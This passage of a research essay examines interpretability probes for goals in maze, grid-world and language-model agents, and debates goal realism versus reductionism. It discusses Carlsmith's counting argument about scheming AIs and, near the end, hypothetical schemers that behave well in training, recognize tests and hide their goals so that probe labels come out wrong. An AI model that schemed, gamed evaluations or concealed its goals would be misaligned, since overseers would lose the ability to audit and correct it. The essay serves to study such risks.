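where h is the activations and the other letters are fitted constants. Moving one square to the right changes the score by u_k in every grid, whatever the activations are. Each label can therefore cover only a single region with straight edges, so this probe couldn't draw scattered walls even if the activations stored every square in a perfectly linear form. Training a separate linear probe for each square would avoid the problem.

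Another result in the same study supports this explanation. When the researchers trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, which requires no coordinates, the linear probe did about as well as the two-layer one. The linear probe's R² was 0.42 before the model's reasoning and 0.47 after it, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the two-layer probe.

### What the map changes after reasoning

When the researchers recorded activations after the model had written its reasoning, just before its answer, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Recall for the goal fell from 83% to 56%, and precision from 15% to 4%. But in the latest version of the paper, the best decoder of the model's upcoming moves predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before it. The earlier activations worked better only for sequences of five or more moves.

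Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the grid to selecting an action. A similar shift occurs in the maze network, where middle layers encoded the cheese's location and late channels tracked the mouse's next move. A goal probe trained on activations after reasoning could likewise read the move instead of the goal. The model can still attend to the grid and its own written reasoning, so the last few tokens need not encode the goal's position. The lower scores therefore don't show that the model has lost that information.

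### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

An agent that heads for the wrong square may be pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map. To test this, the researchers compared each move with the optimal moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

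The reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the true grid but only 90.1% on the decoded map. Combining these figures with the share of mistakes that each map explains gives the moves that were optimal on one map only:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only on the true grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1.3% of all moves | 8.6% of all moves |
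| 15 × 15 | 12.8% of all moves | 13.1% of all moves |

If the decoded map faithfully copied what the model acts on, it should predict the model's moves better than the true grid does. It predicts them less well on small grids and no better on large ones. Some of the map's errors presumably come from the probe rather than the model.

The researchers point out that choosing a single square for the agent and for the goal discards the map's uncertainty. When they allowed up to ten likely positions, more of the moves were optimal on the decoded maps. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the model represents. A better control would be to shift the goal on the true grid in a random direction by the probe's typical error, and count how many mistakes become optimal by chance.

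### The missing baselines

Arghal and colleagues compared probes across layers, grid sizes and probe types, but they did not report raw-input or untrained-network baselines or a shuffled-label control for the map probes. Because the raw text lists what is on every square, an untrained network would be a more informative baseline than the raw input. It would show how much information about the grid reaches the last three tokens through random connections.

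A probe that receives only the coordinates and the grid size would also be a useful baseline. In the example prompts, the outer ring of the grid is all wall. The reported accuracy and recall figures imply that an average 7 × 7 grid has roughly 29 wall squares, 24 of them in the ring. Labelling the ring as wall and everything else as open floor would then be right for about 42 of the 49 squares, or 86%, compared with 72% for the two-layer probe, and would use no activations. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of a map. The figures for the goal's location are much stronger evidence, because this rule never finds the goal.

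The researchers compared the decoder of upcoming moves only with random guessing among four moves. They also tried decoders of different sizes, and the largest did not consistently do best, which they take as evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself. But a large decoder might also do worse because it overfits, especially with only 3,000 training runs.

The latest version of the paper adds activation swaps between pairs of 7 × 7 grids. When the two grids required different moves, swapping activations at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens for the squares that differed. Swapping them at every layer always changed it. When both grids required the same move, the swap left the move unchanged in all 144 cases. The information that determines the move therefore seems to be spread over several layers, and these swaps don't show that the model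 uses what the probe reads at any one of them.

### Combining the probes with the key layouts

The study tested behaviour in layouts with useless keys and probed activations in layouts without keys, but it did not test its goal probes in the key layouts. Its map probes have no label for a key. Arghal and colleagues have released activations for the layout with a door, but their data page lists only the recorded runs for the layout without a door.

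A first step would be to run the existing probe on both layouts and check whether it classifies the key's square as a goal. The probe was trained on grids without keys, so it might classify any unfamiliar object as a goal. Running it on the same grids with a meaningless letter in place of the key would control for that.

A full decorrelated test would train a new probe to predict whether the agent needs the key. In the two existing layouts, a key is needed exactly when the grid contains a door, so a probe could succeed by detecting the door's symbol. Two more kinds of grid would separate these features:

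| Grid, with a key in each | Door in the text | Key needed |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the only route | yes | yes |
| No door | no | no |
| A locked door, but an equally short route avoids it | yes | no |
| A locked door, and the agent already carries another key | yes | no |

The last grid is easy to set up because the prompt already states whether the agent is carrying a key. One probe would be trained on the first two rows only, and a reference probe on all four. Testing both on new grids of all four kinds would show whether the first had learned to detect doors. Probes on the raw text would need the same training and testing, because combining the door's symbol with the carrying status gives the right answer for three of the four rows.

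The test also has to separate whether a key is needed from whether the model will go for it next. The model almost always fetches a necessary key and usually ignores a useless one, so the most informative runs are the 17% in which it collects a useless key. Because the model's replies are partly random, the same grid can produce both a detour to the key and a direct route. Before the model starts reasoning about its first move, the activations are the same in both runs, so no probe on them can predict which route it will take. The activations differ after the reasoning, but so does the reasoning text, which may include an explicit plan to fetch the key. The raw-observation baseline for this test should therefore include the model's reasoning as well as the grid.

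## What a probe that passes the test shows about having a goal

Suppose a probe for the cheese's position passes every test described so far. It finds the cheese in mazes where the cheese and the corner are far apart, it is more accurate than the same kind of probe on the raw picture, and it doesn't just follow the mouse's next move. The network then represents where the cheese is. Whether reaching the cheese is the network's goal depends partly on what a goal is, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about that.

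### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024) distinguish two views of goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Goal realists think that goals are fundamental, and that an AI contains a goal which explains what it does. Goal reductionists, including Belrose and Pope, think that talk of goals is a way of categorizing patterns of behaviour. On their view, an AI learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and people may choose to describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

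The distinction matters because of a counting argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could earn it with a very wide range of long-term goals. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so training seems likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

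Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Almost all functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to others, yet the network learns to add. Counting possibilities works only if they are about equally likely, and Belrose and Pope reject that assumption. They also attack goal realism, the view that goals come first and cause behaviour, because someone could use it to defend the assumption for goals alone. Belrose later described that attack as "an argument in the alternative", which readers don't need if they already reject the assumption.

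Carlsmith describes, without endorsing, the realist picture, in which an AI might have a "goal slot" and a separate engine, made up of its knowledge and planning ability, that pursues whatever the slot contains. Training could then replace the goal without changing the engine. Carlsmith considers it very much an open question whether trained networks are built this way, and contrasts this "clean" goal-directedness with a "messy" kind in which goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together. Turning a messy network into a schemer might take extensive changes, and its motives might make it worse at its work, just as an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity will probably do it worse than someone who enjoys it. But messy agents can still seek power, as humans do.

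If a network had a goal slot, an auditor could try to find it and read it. Colognese and Jozdien began their research on the maze networks with a similar hope. An objective is the criterion by which an agent selects its actions, and their examples are the evaluation function that guides a chess engine's search and the stored temperature that a thermostat uses to switch the heating on.

### Flies, black dots and surgery plans

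One of Belrose and Pope's arguments concerns the same problem as the coin and the wall. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor insisted there must be a fact about which one the frog is after, and rejected the theory of natural selection for failing to explain it. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that there is no inner goal with such precise content. Evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in situations that are likely to come up.

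The CoinRun results support part of each position. Training gave the agent no reason to prefer the wall to the coin, but it ran past the coin once the coin was moved, so there was a fact about which of the two it was pursuing. A reductionist can accept this, since Belrose and Pope tie goals to what an agent would do in any possible scenario, including ones that never occur. The result is harder to reconcile with their claim that reductionism makes an AI's goals easy to predict from the behaviour in its training data, because seeking coins and running right looked the same in CoinRun's training. However, they list as an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

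In the discussion under the essay, one reader pointed out that, in the same experiments, placing the coin randomly in about 2% of levels mostly fixed the problem, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels. The reader took this to suggest that counting policies is a poor guide to what training produces. Another replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, and that a capable schemer could pass any training level whatever its goal, so a few extra levels might not correct it.

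Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner goal might not matter even if a network had one. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N surgery plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier is an explicit inner objective, and a probe could read its output perfectly. But the system's choice also depends on which plans the language model proposes. With a very large N, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The example shows that an inner objective can be a poor summary of what a system does, but the objective is still relevant, because replacing the classifier would change which plans the system picks.

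One critic of the essay compared goals to nuclear explosions. An explosion consists only of neutrons and splitting atoms, but the concept is useful for prediction. Similarly, someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will promote a pawn to a knight when that is the best move, even if it has never done so. A list of its past moves gives no reason to expect this. The argument supports describing systems as having goals, and doing so accurately, but doesn't require them to have a goal slot.

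### The full experiment

To find out as much as possible about one maze agent trained with the cheese in the corner, a researcher would combine the tests from the earlier cases:

1. Train a probe for the cheese's position on mazes with the cheese in the corner, and test it on mazes with the cheese elsewhere.
2. Train a reference probe on mazes with the cheese at random squares, and test it on new mazes of the same kind.
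3. Train the same kinds of probe on the raw picture and on an untrained network.
4. Run the agent on conflict levels, including some where the mouse's next move leads towards neither the cheese nor the corner, and check which of the three each probe follows.
5. Edit the activations so that the probe reads a different position, and see whether the mouse goes there. For comparison, make random edits of the same size.

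High accuracy on decorrelated data isn't enough to pass. Klein illustrates this with two scores, T and T + αN, where T is the target feature, N is another feature and α is between 0 and 1. Let T be 1 if a coin is visible and −1 if not, let N be 1 if the end wall is visible and −1 if not, and let α be 0.5. The second score is then 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5. Its sign always matches T's, so a probe that outputs it is 100% accurate, even though the wall shifts the score by 1. The researcher therefore also has to compare scores between levels that differ only in the wall.

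At a single junction, the instruction "go up" has the same effect as a target that lies up, so the researcher also needs to test the edit in mazes with different walls. If the edit changes the target, the mouse should take whatever route leads there. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a goal's ability to combine with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for it in rats by changing what an outcome is worth, for example by moving the water in a maze. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, and as evidence of a habit if it keeps going. A network with fixed weights and no memory can't learn that the water has moved, so for the maze agent the change has to be visible in the picture.

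No study was found that runs all five parts on one agent. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a similar set of tests, but for a different kind of variable. Its agents learn tasks with a hidden automaton, a simple machine that switches between a fixed number of states. The researchers train a linear probe to read the current state and score it by

recovery = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)

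where majority accuracy is what a probe would get by always naming the most common state. If that is 60%, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of 0.75. They add a control task, a fully supervised network that shows what the architecture can learn, and edits along the probe's direction with random edits of equal size for comparison. They also run a probe on random play, because an agent that keeps the automaton in a few states makes them easier to predict. But the state of an automaton is a fact about the task, and an agent can track it whatever its goal.

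Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, come closer. They asked the 32-billion-parameter coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder to write programs that perform two to four operations in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked for the next operation in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier text. To find the relevant heads, they copied head outputs from the model's run on a prompt in one programming language into its run on a prompt in another. They selected the heads whose copied outputs made the model begin the first prompt's operation in the second prompt's language. This method favors heads that encode the operation over heads that encode the particular text that carries it out.

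They then used the outputs of the 122 selected heads to make the model describe the coming operation in words. The description was right about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line and over 90% of the time at the indentation, three tokens before the operation began. When they copied the outputs at the indentation into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there about 87% of the time on average. The goal could therefore be read before the action, and the same goal led to different actions in different settings.

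The study has no proxy that coincided with the goal in training. In its prompts, the operation the model is about to perform is also the next one in the instructions, so the heads might encode either the instruction or the model's own plan. Cases where the model is about to deviate from its instructions would distinguish the two. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model seems to reread the instructions repeatedly instead of carrying one stored goal forward. They conclude that the encoding isn't a goal if a goal has to be a single state that lasts until the task is done. They think it is a goal on Fodor's account, which requires only that the content is explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour.

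### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | What a goal realist might conclude | What a goal reductionist might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The coincident probe fails, but the reference probe finds the cheese | The first probe had the wrong label | The first probe had the wrong label |
| The reference probe only ties with the raw-observation baseline | The goal may be elsewhere, for example in the weights | The activations may just contain a copy of the picture |
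| The probe beats its baselines, but the edit does no more than a random one | The probe found an unused copy, or the wrong direction | Information about an object isn't a goal |
| The edit causes the same move whatever the walls | The edit changed an action that a goal may have caused | The edit triggered a heuristic |
| The edit sends the mouse to a new place by a suitable route, but only in familiar kinds of maze | The agent has a messy sort of goal | The agent has heuristics that certain situations activate |
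| The same works in unfamiliar mazes, and for kinds of object the agent never pursued in training | The agent has something like a goal slot | The edit changed the mechanism behind the behaviour we call a goal |

Both sides could keep their views of what goals are under any of these outcomes. A reductionist can accept a decodable target position and even a successful edit, because behaviour that fits a goal must have some cause inside the network. A realist can say after a failed edit that the goal is somewhere else.

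However, the experiment can test what each view implies about how networks are built. Belrose and Pope expect training to produce heuristics, because fully separating the goal from the engine would require the network to retain information that is useless for its current goal in case it needs it for another. The last outcome would count against this expectation, since heuristics for reaching cheese wouldn't make an agent good at reaching unfamiliar objects. Edits that kept failing outside familiar mazes would count against a goal slot. The maze policy is closest to the second-to-last row, since it followed edits to its cheese channels, but less reliably far from its usual route.

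Neither result would settle the argument about scheming. Finding a goal slot would not rescue the counting argument, because training could reliably fill the slot with the intended goal. The lack of a slot would not make an AI safe either. The critic who brought up chess similarly argues that if an AI version of Fodor's frog filled the world with flies that are also black dots, it wouldn't matter to us which of the two it wanted.

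### Beliefs about the target

If a researcher edits the cheese's position in the network and the mouse goes to the new place, the edit may have changed only the mouse's belief about where the cheese is and left its goal the same. Colognese and Jozdien concede that their criteria can't separate an objective from other information the agent uses to choose actions, such as its model of the world.

A maze with two objects could separate them. Suppose the cheese is on the left, a gem is on the right, and the agent normally goes for the cheese. Two quite different edits would send it right:

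| Edit | Cheese position read by a probe | Gem position read by a probe | Mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | right | left |
| Swap the believed positions | right | left | right |
| Change the goal from cheese to gem | left | right | right |

The mouse behaves the same way in the last two rows, so the researcher has to check the position probes after the edit. An edit that redirects the mouse and leaves both positions unchanged is better evidence of a goal variable.

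To find such a variable with a probe, the researcher needs examples in which the agent's goal differs. These could come from the key-collecting agent in Heist, which pursues different things at different times, or from a language model that gets its goal from the prompt. An agent that always wants cheese can't provide such examples. Its preference for cheese over gems may be fixed in the weights, while only the cheese's position changes from maze to maze.

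### Information the policy doesn't use

A probe can also read a variable that has little influence on what the agent does. Researchers trained a transformer agent with about 5 million weights for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. They trained linear probes to read which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often show what it should do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

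The researchers took this to mean that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations. The tie between the probe and the baseline is weak evidence for that, because a baseline that is already accurate leaves little room for activations to do better. The failed edits are stronger evidence, though they rule out only the directions the researchers tried.

Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transferred some of the changed weights back to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make it as good at the new task as the copy. The researchers think these weights strengthen immediate reactions rather than redirect any long-term planning. They found separate sets of weights for particular goals, but no single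 set that could be changed to give the agent an arbitrary goal. The extra training could have created the cow-hunting goal, so the original agent may not have contained one. Still, the result shows that a small change can redirect an agent that has no apparent goal slot, at least towards tasks that were already useful to it.

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a much clearer probe result. Two agents had to reach goals at the ends of three corridors without colliding. Agent A knew its own goal but could only infer agent B's by watching B move. A linear probe on A's activations predicted B's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 (chance level) at the start and 0.903 by the fifth step.

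The author then added the probe's direction for a different corridor to A's activations during play. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour didn't change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. The author's explanation is that the direction that best predicts B's corridor isn't the one A's policy uses. A may also have had little reason to react, because it still had to reach its own goal.

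The F1 of 0.903 has other weaknesses as evidence of what A has inferred. By the fifth step, B's position may reveal its corridor, and the author reports no raw-observation baseline. The two agents also shared one set of weights, so, as the author points out, A may represent B's corridor using features that the network learned for choosing its own corridor. Even a successful edit would have changed A's belief about B, not A's goal.

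### Networks whose task could not be read from their weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that probes cannot find goals because goals are not directly encoded. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers performed at chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to the many ways different networks can realize the same goal.

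This result has only limited bearing on the probes for coins and cheese. Those probes read activations, and each of them was trained and tested on a single network. Weights are much harder to compare between networks. If a network has a hidden layer of 10 units, for example, its units can be reordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing anything it computes. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ there are infinitely many equivalent versions, since

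W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

for every invertible matrix M. A classifier that sees only the separate weights may fail even if the product W₂W₁ clearly identifies the task. A probe trained on one network avoids this problem because the arrangement of its units stays fixed.

The experiment is more relevant to a goal that never changes within a network, such as a fixed preference for cheese over gems. An auditor who tried to read such a goal from the weights, using a classifier trained on other agents, would face the problem that Rajcic and Søgaard describe. But their networks only sorted points into classes and took no actions, so it is a stretch to call the tasks goals.

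Their conceptual objections apply more widely. They would say that a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow can be directed towards cheese without representing it. Yellow is a proxy here, and a maze with another yellow object would show whether the mouse can tell that object from cheese. The test would not show whether the mouse wants any cheese or one particular kind. No finite set of mazes can separate the intended goal from every feature that might coincide with it.

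Relying on behaviour alone doesn't avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure that rates an agent as more goal-directed the better its actions can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing for something. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for reaching cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. On coincident data, such a measure couldn't distinguish the coin from the wall either. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

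### Agents that might recognize the test

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, which failed partly because researchers had not made clear what would count as evidence. It recommends control conditions, clearer theories and less unwarranted mentalistic language. A researcher who has run the full experiment can report that a particular direction carries the cheese's position and that editing it redirects the mouse in some mazes, but these results don't establish that the mouse wants cheese.

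A schemer would be harder to test than a mouse. In training, it would behave like a model that has the intended goal, so a conflict level would have to offer it a chance to gain power. If the schemer recognized the test, it might behave well there too. Arghal and colleagues cite the possibility of such deception as one reason to look inside models. But a reference probe needs labelled examples in which the two goals conflict, and if those labels come from behaviour, a schemer that hides its goal will make them wrong. Researchers could instead fit the probe on models trained to have known hidden goals, but they would then have to show that it also works on a model that acquired its goal another way.
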